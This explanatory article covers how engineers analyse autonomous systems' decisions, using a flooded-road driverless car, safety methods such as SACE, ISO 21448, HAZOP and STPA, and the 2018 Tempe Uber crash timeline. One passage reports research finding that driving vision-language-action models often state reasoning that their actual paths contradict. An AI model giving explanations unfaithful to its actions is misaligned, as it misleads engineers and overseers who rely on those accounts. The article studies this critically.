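# Analysable decisions and safe responses to unexpected events in autonomous systems

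## What does it mean for an autonomous system's decisions to be analysable?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can make decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot or an insulin pump that sets its own infusion rate. The engineers who build such systems, and the assessors and regulators who review them, need to work out what a system will decide, why it decided as it did, and what a change to it would alter. Analysability is how well they can do this. It matters a great deal for events that no designer foresaw, because a system that works in streets, hospitals or factory yards will eventually meet some of them.

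### From sensing to acting

A driverless car is on a fast road after heavy rain, and water lies across the lane in a dip ahead. In the sensing stage, the car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) pick up light and echoes from the surface. In the understanding stage, software turns these signals into a description of the road, for instance that standing water begins 80 metres ahead and spans the lane. In the deciding stage, the car selects whether to keep its speed, slow down and drive through, take another route, or stop. In the acting stage, the brakes and steering carry out the choice.

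Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, use this sense-understand-decide-act model to distinguish decisions from understanding. In their examples, a mobile robot's detection of an object in its path is understanding, and the decision is whether to slow down or change course. Similarly, a medical device's classification of a patient's vital signs is understanding, and the decision is whether to increase the medication. Deciding not to increase it can also do harm by delaying treatment. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the distinction is sometimes hard to make, but they make it because wrong understanding may contribute to an accident, while the decision determines whether the outcome is safe.

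In the flooded-road example, distinguishing perception from decision-making helps engineers work out what to repair. If the car mistakes the water for wet asphalt, they need to improve its perception, but if it identifies the flood and drives on, they need to change how it chooses. The driverless-taxi company Waymo described the second kind of failure in its 2026 recall notice, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The distinction is not always clear, because a car must judge both whether there is water on the road and whether it is too deep to cross. It could recognise the flood, misjudge its depth, and then make a choice that would have been sensible in shallow water.

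*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) divides the chain differently, into five functions of autonomous behaviour. Perception interprets the sensor input, and reflection uses it to build and update a model of the surroundings. Goal management then picks the goals that apply at the moment, planning computes actions to meet them, and self-adaptation adjusts the goals and the planning over time. Separating goal management from planning helps distinguish two reasons a car might enter the water. It might have ranked punctual arrival too high, or it might have ranked safety first and planned badly. Because self-adaptation changes the system over time, an analysis of last month's system may no longer fit the one on the road.

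Whichever division one prefers, the system bases its decisions only on its own picture of its surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues call this picture the belief state and distinguish it from the real-world state. The two unavoidably differ. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, describes the scene that a vehicle or a human driver perceives as "an incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth" (ISO, 2022).

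Because of that difference, watching a system from outside can mislead. Harel and colleagues imagine a factory delivery vehicle that drives safely between two posts slightly further apart than its own width. It may have measured the gap correctly, or it may have misclassified one of the posts and passed through by luck. The manoeuvre looks the same either way, so only a tester who also checks what the vehicle registered can tell the two cases apart. Before building anything, teams can also tabulate the system's possible beliefs, the actual situation and the available options against one another.

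### Analysability and its neighbours

The word "analysability" comes from software engineering. Under ISO/IEC 25010:2023, the international standard for software product quality, a product is analysable if people can effectively and efficiently examine it to assess what an intended change to one or more parts would affect, to diagnose deficiencies or causes of failure, or to find the parts that need modification. The software-architecture documentation project arc42 reproduces this definition.

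A decision arises from a product's parts working together, the data that shaped them, and the surroundings at that moment, so it is not itself one of the parts. The three purposes still apply to decisions, but at different times in a system's life.

Before the car operates, a team wants to know what it will do at the flooded road and how changing that behaviour would affect what it does elsewhere. If the engineers make the car stop more readily for water, it may also stop on roads that are merely wet, and an unexpected stop is also dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there and risks being hit from behind.

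During operation, a person or another component has to see what the system takes to be true and what it is about to do, early enough to step in. ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a quality model for AI systems, includes the related notion of intervenability, the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. It ties intervenability to observing the system's state. The arc42 entry for analysability also mentions mechanisms by which a product analyses its own faults and reports them before a failure.

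Afterwards, investigators ask whether a sensor, a classification or a choice went wrong, and which part to modify. How hard these questions are to answer depends heavily on the design. Harel and colleagues point out that engineers can usually break a conventionally programmed system down into elements with more or less clear roles, whereas developers of machine-learning components tend to train one network from input to output. If a single network maps camera images to steering commands, there may be no separate part that handled the flood, and retraining the network to correct its response to the flood may change how it drives on dry roads.

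Several neighbouring words cover some of this ground, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

Harel and colleagues describe explainability as the ability to say what a system does, set out the mechanisms it uses, or justify a given decision. If a car stops at standing water and displays "standing water ahead" to its passenger, the message justifies that decision. But an engineer cannot tell from the message what the car would do with half as much water, or at night.

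A system's explanation of its decision can be plausible but false. Some recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images, write out reasoning about the scene, and output a path for the car. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026)yields a comparison of the text and the paths in scenes where the text said the car would move left or right. The path from one model, Alpamayo-1.5, ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes and on the opposite side in the other 84. The typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart. The measure is coarse, since a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction, but the text still predicted the side on which the path ended no better than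 a coin toss.

A second model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but that agreement does not show that the text guided the car either. When Manalu and colleagues replaced AutoVLA's reasoning with meaningless filler, its path on the same set of driving scenes moved about twice as far as when they rewrote the reasoning to state a different decision. The presence of some normal text mattered more than its content. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *CausalDriveBench*. They asked 13 models what in a scene causes the car's behaviour, and also had models draw the path the car should take if the scene were different. Across models, accuracy on the questions had no statistical correlation with accuracy of the paths.

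ISO/IEC define transparency as the degree to which stakeholders get appropriate information about an AI system, which can include logs, design choices, training data and a description of the components. In the flood case, transparency could give an investigator a very helpful log entry showing that the car estimated the water to be five centimetres deep just before it entered half a metre. But a manufacturer could publish every number inside a large neural network and outsiders would still learn little about what the car would do next.

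Predictability is the ability to say in advance what a system will do, with or without knowing why. If a car stops at every patch of water, a neighbour who has watched it for a week can predict that it will stop at the next one, but cannot say what to change so that it tells a puddle from a flood. ISO/IEC observe that conventional algorithms usually return the same result for the same input. A system that keeps learning while in use may not, which makes it harder to predict.

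Finally, a system is verifiable if someone can show that it meets a stated requirement. Harel and colleagues give the example of an electrical switch that must close when the temperature reaches 80 degrees. Engineers know how to build and check such a switch. Harel and colleagues add that it is far from clear how to even write the requirement for a component that learned from examples of good and bad outcomes. And a car verified against all its requirements can still drive into a flood if none of them covers standing water.

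Analysability draws on all four. Logs supply the data, and a sound explanation or a verified property can answer part of a question. Analysability adds the question of whether a person who understands why the car entered the water can also say which change would have kept it out, and what else that change would do.

### The operating domain and the safety case

The developers of a driverless car claim that it is safe only in certain conditions, which make up its operating domain. For road vehicles the usual term is operational design domain. ISO's version covers place, time and environment, as well as the condition of the automated system itself, such as its speed and the range of its sensors. Hawkins and colleagues use the broader term operational domain model for any autonomous system, and define it as the scope within which the developers can demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe.

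Much depends on how finely the developers describe the system's domain. Hawkins and colleagues note that "walls" and "doors" are too coarse for an office robot, because lidar may fail to detect a translucent door, so the description must also include the material. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for "children" and "adults". By the same reasoning, "rain" is too coarse for the car at the flooded road, where the outcome depends on the depth of the water and the speed of approach. But every added detail multiplies the combinations the team must consider, and eventually there are too many to analyse.

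A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. SACE is a method for producing one. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York first issued it in July 2022 and released version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly changing the part on verification. Its eight stages start with defining the operating context and identifying hazardous scenarios, then cover safety requirements, design, managing failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. SACE is voluntary guidance with a deliberately limited scope. It covers developers' work before deployment, concentrates on single systems rather than collaborating groups, and assumes that "how safe is safe enough?" has already been answered.

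In the SACE method, a hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, a state of the environment, and a decision. For example, a car is following its route, deep water covers the lane, and the car decides to continue. Hawkins and colleagues leave the system's belief state out of this description because they treat a false belief as a possible cause of the failure. Hazards can therefore be listed without assuming why the car made its mistake.

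Hawkins and colleagues accept that an open environment such as a city street presents too many scenarios to specify them all. Some scenarios inside the operating domain will therefore go unidentified, and nobody will have assessed them or put any protection in place.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 gives developers of road vehicles a way to organise this problem. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a vehicle that has no broken part. A companion series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic equipment, while ISO 21448 covers what ISO calls functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance. The car at the flooded road could have both, because its specification may contain no rule for standing water at speed and its sensors may be unable to measure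 depth. An insufficiency has no effect until some feature of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), engineers can look for insufficiencies in the whole vehicle or in its sensing, planning or acting elements, so the search can follow the same chain as the analysis of a decision.

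The standard sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know of them. Applied to water on the road, the four classes might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A flooded dip that the team has studied and that the car may enter at speed | A shallow puddle that the car crosses safely |
| **Unknown** | Water that hides a washed-out road surface, which nobody on the team has considered | An odd reflection on a wet road, which nobody has considered and which does not affect the car |

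Developers have to reduce the risk in both the known and unknown hazardous classes. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they evaluate the risk of each known scenario explicitly, whereas for unknown scenarios they must show by statistics-based testing that the risk is low enough. The risk of a class depends on how often its scenarios occur and how severe the harm would be, not just on how many scenarios it contains, so a rare flood that drowns a passenger can outweigh a thousand scraped bumpers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the approach as shrinking the unknown hazardous class until no unreasonable risk remains. The standard also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field after release, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

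The scheme is good for directing effort, because a scenario that engineers discover moves from unknown to known, and they can then address it. It is less useful for scenarios that stay undiscovered. Engineers can gather statistical evidence that these are rare, but they can't use it to predict what the car will do when it meets one.

### Unexpected events

In ISO 21448, "unknown" means unknown to people. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) instead defines the unexpected relative to the system. An object, event or state is unexpected if the system has no representation of the concept it belongs to, or has one but cannot effectively match the object, event or state to it while running. For example, standing water on a road is unexpected for a car whose software has no category for it. It is also unexpected for a car that has the category but fails to apply it because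 low sun is reflecting off the water.

An event can be unexpected for the car but not for its designers, or the reverse. Designers may have thought hard about floods, but a particular flood may still be unexpected for the car because of glare. Conversely, a street juggler whom no designer imagined may fit the car's category of pedestrian and so count as expected, even if the car predicts his movements poorly. The definition also suits single things better than combinations. A flood, a police officer waving traffic on and an ambulance behind may each match a category, but the difficulty may come from their arriving together.

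How the software stores information affects what happens to an object it can't identify. Marron and colleagues warn that a system that can record objects only as members of a class is likely to put an unfamiliar object in the wrong class or leave it out of the record. They favour an alternative by Parsons and Wand, in which a system describes objects by their properties whether or not it can classify them. The car could then record "flat, reflective, spans the lane, absent from the map" even if it had no class for floods. This difference matters considerably to an investigator, because the logs contain no trace of an object that the system dropped.

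Could better preparation make unexpected events disappear? Marron and colleagues think not, and give five reasons:

1. People will invent new objects and systems after the autonomous system is in use, and its owners may not install updates, if any exist.
2. Developers short of time and money choose to leave out some unlikely events and count on other help, such as people nearby.
3. Successful systems spread around the world, into places that their developers did not know.
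4. Rich environments contain so many variables and actors that no testing or verification tool can work through all the combinations.
5. Criminals, hackers and foreign bodies will attack the system, and they look for precisely the weaknesses for which nobody prepared.

Some of these reasons are easier to address than others. A larger budget would reduce the omissions that developers make to save money, and a company can refuse to operate in cities it has not studied. Covering every combination of features is harder, because just thirty yes-or-no features of a street produce more than a billion combinations. Developers also cannot control what inventors and attackers do.

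Marron and colleagues nevertheless argue that systems can handle unexpected events, since people do so all the time, though not always successfully. They give the example of motorists in Japan in 2011 who came upon a tsunami wave, made U-turns and drove away. Courts likewise ask what a reasonable person would have done in a situation that no rulebook described. Marron and colleagues suggest that designers can supply general rules, such as slowing down when the system cannot make sense of what is happening.

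Judging how a system will handle unforeseen events requires analysing how it makes decisions. A reviewer can check the system's response to a foreseen event against a list of required responses, but the list has no entry for an unforeseen one. Harel and colleagues give the example of a valet-parking robot. Customers and regulators may reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep under it, what it would do then, and how it would react to a person who ran after it shouting. Its developers need good answers to these questions, and they also have to persuade people that the robot will behave acceptably in situations nobody has yet described. For those situations, reviewers can inspect in advance only how the system decides: what it can represent, which goals take priority when they conflict, and what it does when its categories don't fit.

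In common situations, there is a strong argument for trusting an opaque system with an excellent record over a clear one with a poor record. The argument weakens as events become rarer, because the record then contains few or no relevant cases and a reviewer has little to examine except the decision process. Inspecting that process does not guarantee safety either. A rule to slow down when the system cannot interpret its surroundings may be clear on paper, but it will not be triggered if the car's software misclassifies a flooded road as wet asphalt and registers no problem.

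## How can a team analyse decisions before the system is built?

Before a driverless car exists, its developers have no logs or journeys to study, but they can still write down the choices it will face, the circumstances in which it will face them, and where each choice would lead. This work makes up Activities 5 to 8 of SACE, the York guidance on safety cases. A team starts with a description of the operating domain and a set of tasks the system will perform there, and finishes with a list of hazardous scenarios.

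### Breaking a task into steps

In Activity 5, the team takes one task, fixes where it starts and ends, and lists the steps in between. Some steps are understanding points, where the system needs a fact about its surroundings, and the team words each as a yes-or-no question. Others are decision points, where the system must choose among actions. The team then marks the steps where the system may interact with something in the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues warn against listing only the interactions the task calls for. For an insulin pump, the list includes interactions with nurses and other medical devices as well as with the patient.

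For the car on the flooded road, one understanding point is "does deep water cover the lane ahead?", and the decision point that follows is how to respond. The yes-or-no wording lets the team draw up a table later, but the team must also define "deep", because a depth that a van can cross at walking pace may stall or lift a low car at speed.

### Crossing reality with belief

In Activity 6, the team lists the options at each decision point and combines every option with the real state of the surroundings and the system's belief state. The team then judges the outcome of each combination.

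Hawkins and colleagues work through the example of a robot that may have an object in its path. It can carry on at the same speed, carry on more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. If the object is there and the robot has detected it, carrying on at the same speed ends in a collision, slowing down makes the collision less severe, changing path is safe, and stopping may obstruct others. If the robot has not detected the object, carrying on at the same speed also ends in a collision, although the choice was reasonable given the information it had. Hawkins and colleagues mark changing path as impossible in this case, presumably because the robot has no reason to steer round an object it has not detected.

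The printed table is an extract that leaves out false alarms, in which the path is clear but the robot believes something is in it. In the roundabout example, the car can enter the roundabout or stop and wait. If it stops for a cyclist who is not there, a driver behind may run into it. Analysts who consider only real cyclists will miss this risk, and stopping will seem the cautious option every time. Engineers need to know about the risk when they tune the detector, because making it miss fewer cyclists usually makes it report more that do not exist. A table without false alarms would show only the benefit of that change.

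The team can also grade how severe the harm would be. In examples from Hawkins and colleagues, a robot that hits an adult may cause a bruise, while the same impact may break a small child's bones. A wet floor can make either collision worse because the robot's wheels slip when it brakes.

The full table for the flooded road has 16 rows, one for each combination of two real states, two belief states and four options. In every row, the road is fast, there is traffic behind the car, and there is a turning before the dip.

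| Row | Deep water in the lane? | Car believes there is? | Option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Continue | Hazardous: enters deep water at speed |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Slow | Hazardous: enters deep water more slowly |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Stop in lane | Avoids the water, but may be hit from behind |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Another route | Safe |
| 5 | Yes | No | Continue | Hazardous: enters deep water at speed |
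| 6 | Yes | No | Slow | Hazardous: enters deep water more slowly |
| 7 | Yes | No | Stop in lane | Avoids the water by luck, but may be hit from behind |
| 8 | Yes | No | Another route | Safe by luck |
| 9 | No | Yes | Continue | Safe only because the belief is false |
| 10 | No | Yes | Slow | Safe only because the belief is false |
| 11 | No | Yes | Stop in lane | Hazardous: needless stop, may be hit from behind |
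| 12 | No | Yes | Another route | Safe but slower |
| 13 | No | No | Continue | Correct decision |
| 14 | No | No | Slow | Safe but needless |
| 15 | No | No | Stop in lane | Hazardous: needless stop, may be hit from behind |
| 16 | No | No | Another route | Safe but needless |

Half of the rows can end in harm. The car enters deep water in four of them and stops in a lane with traffic behind it in the other four. A hazardous outcome does not rule out an option by itself, because stopping may still be the best choice in row 3 if the turning is closed.

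Rows 1 and 5 have the same outcome, but row 1 calls for a repair to the car's choices and row 5 for a repair to its perception. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate analysis for each kind of problem. One covers decisions that would be undesirable even if the system's model of the world were perfect, and the other covers how errors in that model could lead to hazardous decisions.

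Row 9 is easy to overlook because nobody gets hurt. The car wrongly believes that it is heading for a flood and drives on anyway. If the flood were real, the same choice would lead to the outcome in row 1.

### Writing the scenarios and checking them

In Activity 7, the team writes up the harmful rows as hazardous scenarios, each consisting of a task, an environment state and a decision. It leaves out the belief state, which counts only as a possible cause.

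Leaving the false belief out of the scenario shortens the list and makes each scenario cover more cases. Rows 1 and 5 become one scenario because the water and the decision are the same in both, and the eight harmful rows reduce to four scenarios. Under a safety requirement written against "continues into deep water", the car must stay out whether it misread the surface, misjudged the depth or ranked punctuality too high. If the team had included the false belief, the scenario would not cover a car that recognised the flood and drove in. The beliefs stay in the separate record of the decision analysis, where engineers can use them to look for causes.

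In Activity 8, validation, the team checks that it has found all the hazardous scenarios, considered every relevant agent, domain element and decision point, and described each scenario precisely enough for someone to derive a requirement from it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a review by an independent, suitably experienced person, or further analysis such as simulating the task to explore other situations and decisions. For a system that operates on a city street, a reviewer who finds missing scenarios still cannot show that the list is complete.

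### How the table grows and how teams cut it

The flood table covers a single fact. Adding another, such as whether a lorry is close behind, multiplies the number of rows by four, because the fact can be true or false and the car can believe it to be true or false. With *n* yes-or-no facts and *k* options, the number of rows is 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ × *k*:

| Facts | Rows with four options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
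| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 4,194,304 |

An analyst who spent one minute on each row would need about eight years without a break to work through the ten-fact table, which covers only one decision point.

Teams therefore have to leave things out, starting with facts that have no bearing on the decision. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) gives the example of a shuttle bus about to enter a British roundabout. A cyclist on the roundabout to the shuttle's right is relevant to its decision, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind it is not.

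Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, offers a strict test of which information a system needs for its decisions. A combination of observations and knowledge is relevant if losing any part of it would make the system perform worse. Rakow models a manoeuvre as a game between the system and its surroundings, set in a model of the world that engineers build at design time. The system has a ranked list of goals and picks the actions that it believes will achieve them. If it does worse when the engineers withhold an observation, that observation is relevant.

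Under this test, relevance depends on the goals. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must slow down for people who want to cross, regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. But if the car also aims to minimise travel time, the number of people becomes relevant, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour may be quicker.

Relevance also depends on what else the system can observe. Suppose the flooded road has a gauge that transmits the water depth, and the car has its own depth sensor. Engineers could remove either one without loss, but not both, so a team that tested each one separately might wrongly discard both. Rakow intends the approach for early design with simple, abstract models. How well the beliefs hold up when the world model leaves something out is left to future work.

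Teams can also cut rows by adding the car's beliefs only where the outcome is bad. Whether the car comes to harm depends on what is really there and what the car does, so they can first judge the 4,096 combinations of ten real facts and four options. That first pass is about a thousand times shorter than the full table. However, it misses bad decisions that happen to end safely, such as when the car drives towards a flood it believes is there but the road is clear.

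Another shortcut is to make a separate table for each fact. Ten tables of 16 rows come to only 160 rows, but they miss harm that occurs only when two facts are true together. For example, a hard stop may be safe if the road is wet or if a lorry is close behind, but dangerous if both are true.

Dropping every row that someone has judged safe can hide hazards. The York researchers' own tables give different outcomes for very similar cases. Osborne and colleagues give the outcome as "safe but inefficient" for a robot that stops and waits at a blind corner with an object in its path, but Hawkins and colleagues give a possible obstruction hazard for a robot that stops for an object in its path. A team that accepted the first rating and dropped the row would not consider what happens if a stationary robot blocks a corridor during a fire evacuation.

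### A trial on delivery robots

Osborne and colleagues call their version of the method decision safety analysis. Its five steps are close to the SACE activities:

1. Identify the environment variables that are relevant to the task.
2. Identify the decisions and define the options.
3. Enumerate the combinations of real state, belief state and option.
4. Judge the outcomes and write the hazardous scenarios.
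5. Define mitigations, such as a design change or a safety requirement.

The analysts draw each task as an activity diagram, a type of flow chart, in which diamonds mark the understanding and decision points and circles mark the options.

Osborne and colleagues tried the method on small robots they were developing to deliver packages in a three-floor university building. The robots share the corridors with people and work with the building's management system to open doors and use the lift. The team did the analysis themselves and report no outside participants.

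One of Osborne and colleagues' tables covers a robot that approaches a blind corner with an object in its path. Unlike the SACE extract, it includes the false alarm, in which the robot stops suddenly for a corner that does not exist, and the outcome is listed as "potentially unsafe". The table led to requirements that the robot slow to 0.25 metres per second at a blind corner and give audible and visual alerts, and that the building system enforce lower speeds near such corners. Osborne and colleagues point out that the building system can do this only for permanent corners. If someone leaves a bag against a desk and blocks the robot's view, the robot itself has to notice, perhaps with a depth camera, that it cannot see as far as usual from that spot.

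The blind-corner table also shows how easily a table can combine separate facts. It covers both a corner and an object, but has only one column for the real state and one for the belief. Separate columns for each fact would give 64 rows, some of which would describe a robot that knows about the corner but has missed the object behind it.

Across the whole delivery task, the analysis produced 32 safety requirements, three for the building system and the rest for the robots. Osborne and colleagues had applied it to only one robot system, in a controllable environment, and did not yet claim that it generalises. They had not tried it on several robots deciding at once or on robots that work with people. The analysis also depends on a complete description of the operating domain, because a missing element can hide a critical interaction. Some requirements still lacked numbers, such as the distance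 at which a robot must detect an object, which varies with the robot's size, speed and brakes.

### The same decision under HAZOP and STPA

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, analysts apply guide words to each step of a process to prompt ideas about how it could go wrong. If the step is "brake for the water", "no" suggests a car that never brakes, "less" a car that brakes too gently, "late" a car that brakes at the water's edge, and "other than" a car that swerves into the oncoming lane. The flood table has no row for late braking because it represents the choice as instantaneous.

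Chambers (2025), in slides funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that methods such as HAZOP were designed for conventional systems. Researchers have adapted HAZOP. Molloy (2022) applies it to the perception systems that an autonomous system relies on to make decisions. Guiochet, in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, combines it with UML, a standard set of diagrams for describing software.

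Osborne and colleagues found that the diagrams in Guiochet's method do not make decisions explicit, and they consider the method exhaustive but unfocused. They use HAZOP more narrowly, starting with the decision table and then applying guide words only to the points in the diagram that could contribute to a hazardous outcome. To test this approach, they also ran a full HAZOP on every point, which produced 834 lines of analysis but no new requirements for the robots.

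That is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. Osborne and colleagues compared a full HAZOP with a decision table combined with a partial HAZOP, so their comparison doesn't show what the table can do alone. They carried out both analyses themselves and could easily have missed the same hazard in both. They describe the full HAZOP as very time-consuming but give its length in lines, so the saving in hours is unknown.

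System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from control. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then identify unsafe control actions, and finally work out the scenarios that could lead to them. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out these steps and the ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the command "brake to a stop", they give:

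| How the command is unsafe | On the flooded road |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car does not brake when deep water covers the lane |
| Given | The car brakes to a stop on a clear road with traffic close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The car brakes too late to stop before the water |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The car releases the brakes and rolls into the water |

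The false alarm falls under "given", so an analyst can find it without a column for beliefs. As in SACE, the unsafe action refers to the real state, and the belief is treated as a cause. In a later version of the slides, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster while the craft is in the air, and lists the computer's false belief about the craft's location separately.

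STPA also covers more of the organisation, because Thomas's control diagram includes human operators and operations management as well as the automated controllers. For the flooded road, analysts would then ask whether the operating company's staff should have sent the car another way an hour earlier, which a table for one decision point in the car leaves out. With a decision table, however, analysts must consider every combination of the facts they have chosen, whereas in STPA they have to think of the circumstances in which a command is unsafe. Osborne and colleagues considered STPA when they designed their method but report no trial of STPA on the robots, so their results cannot show which method would find more.

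### States that nobody put in the table

Suppose the water on the road is shallow but has washed away the surface underneath. The flood table has no column for this, but the situation still fits row 13, where there is no deep water, the car believes there is none, and it continues. That row lists continuing as the correct decision, so the team has marked as safe a situation it never considered. HAZOP and STPA have the same problem. A guide word can lead an analyst to "the car does not brake", but the analyst still has to think of a missing road surface to see why the car needed to brake.

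A team can make this easier to catch by writing down what each safe outcome assumes. Osborne and colleagues include assumptions and preconditions in their analysis, such as the robot having enough battery charge for its task. For row 13, the assumption would be that the road under the water is intact. A reviewer can question that assumption, or an engineer can look for a sensor to check it.

The tables can also be improved by allowing for doubt. The SACE tables record beliefs as true or false, so they cannot represent a car that is unsure whether the water is deep. Rakow instead models a belief as the set of worlds that the system considers possible, so a car can consider both "flood" and "wet asphalt" possible. Adding "cannot tell" as a third belief value brings the flood table to 24 rows, and the team then has to decide what the car should do when in doubt. This helps if the car is unsure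 about the washed-out road, but not if it is confident in a wrong belief.

People outside the team may also know of states that it missed. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) propose interviewing train drivers and reading reports of past incidents. If the team finds a new source of hazard, it updates its description of the operating domain and repeats the earlier steps. The researchers developed the proposal for a still hypothetical light-rail system in Berlin, so they had no working train to try it on. For the flooded road, a team could ask local drivers and highway crews similar questions.

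A team cannot easily tell when it has searched enough. McDermid and colleagues say one concern at this stage is whether the scenarios are sufficient, and they concede that their approach does not specify exactly how much evidence a safety case needs.

The table gives some guidance about states it doesn't list, because the safety of some options depends less on what is in the road. Taking another route is safe in all four combinations of reality and belief, and it would also keep the car away from a washed-out surface, provided the other road is sound. But a car that believes the road ahead is clear has no reason to take another route.

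## How can people find out why a system decided as it did?

After an autonomous car drives into deep water, investigators can measure the water and interview witnesses, but this evidence doesn't show how the car's software classified the water or which options it evaluated. To find that out, they need the car's records or a way to rerun the same software on the same inputs.

### What a record must hold

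To reconstruct a decision, investigators need data from every stage between sensing and acting. For the flooded road, the record would include:

| What to record | Example | What investigators could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images, lidar and radar returns, speed | Whether the sensors picked up the water at all |
| Belief state | "Wet asphalt, no standing water" | Whether the car misread the road or chose badly |
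| Options considered | Continue, slow, stop, take the turning | Whether the car rejected the turning or never considered it |
| Rule or score that chose | Punctual arrival outweighed a small risk from the wet road | Which part of the decision process to change |
| Command and response | Keep speed; the car kept its speed | Whether the car carried out its decision |
| Software version and times | Version number, and a time for each entry | Which program to examine, and what came first |

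People are most likely to overlook the belief state when nothing has gone wrong. The factory vehicle that drives between two posts may have misclassified one of them, but nobody investigates a successful delivery, and the same mistake could cause a collision the next day. Harel and colleagues therefore want test and simulation tools to report the actual surroundings, the system's internal state, and its perception of the surroundings in terms that engineers can read. A tester could then count a wrong belief as a failure even if the manoeuvre was safe. Wrong beliefs are easier to identify in a simulator, where the true state is available, than on a road, where somebody has to establish it afterwards.

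A record is also more useful if the software is deterministic, meaning that it always performs the same action when it is in the same state. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a US workshop series, calls the ability to trace the root cause of failures critical and notes that determinism makes tracing easier. If a program uses random numbers, or if its result depends on the order in which sensor messages arrive, the record has to include those numbers or that order too.

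Existing rules require less than the table sets out. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for several groups, including accident investigators, but it is voluntary. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these entries to establish who was in control and when, but not whether the car mistook a flood for wet asphalt.

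Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article specifies the purposes of the logs but lets the developer decide exactly what data to record. Article 12 does not apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act leaves road vehicles largely to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

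### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline based on the driving system's data. Uber supplied the data, and investigators checked the speeds and other vehicle movements against separate records in Volvo's control modules. The timeline below is shortened. The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left.

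| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Plan or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
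| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer round; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but for over four of those seconds the software predicted no collision. It normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software disregarded the earlier positions, so it often treated the walking woman as stationary. If an object stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle long enough for the software to predict movement, the predicted path followed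 the object's lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions, and their training prepared them for it, so this was a known hazardous scenario in the terms of ISO 21448.

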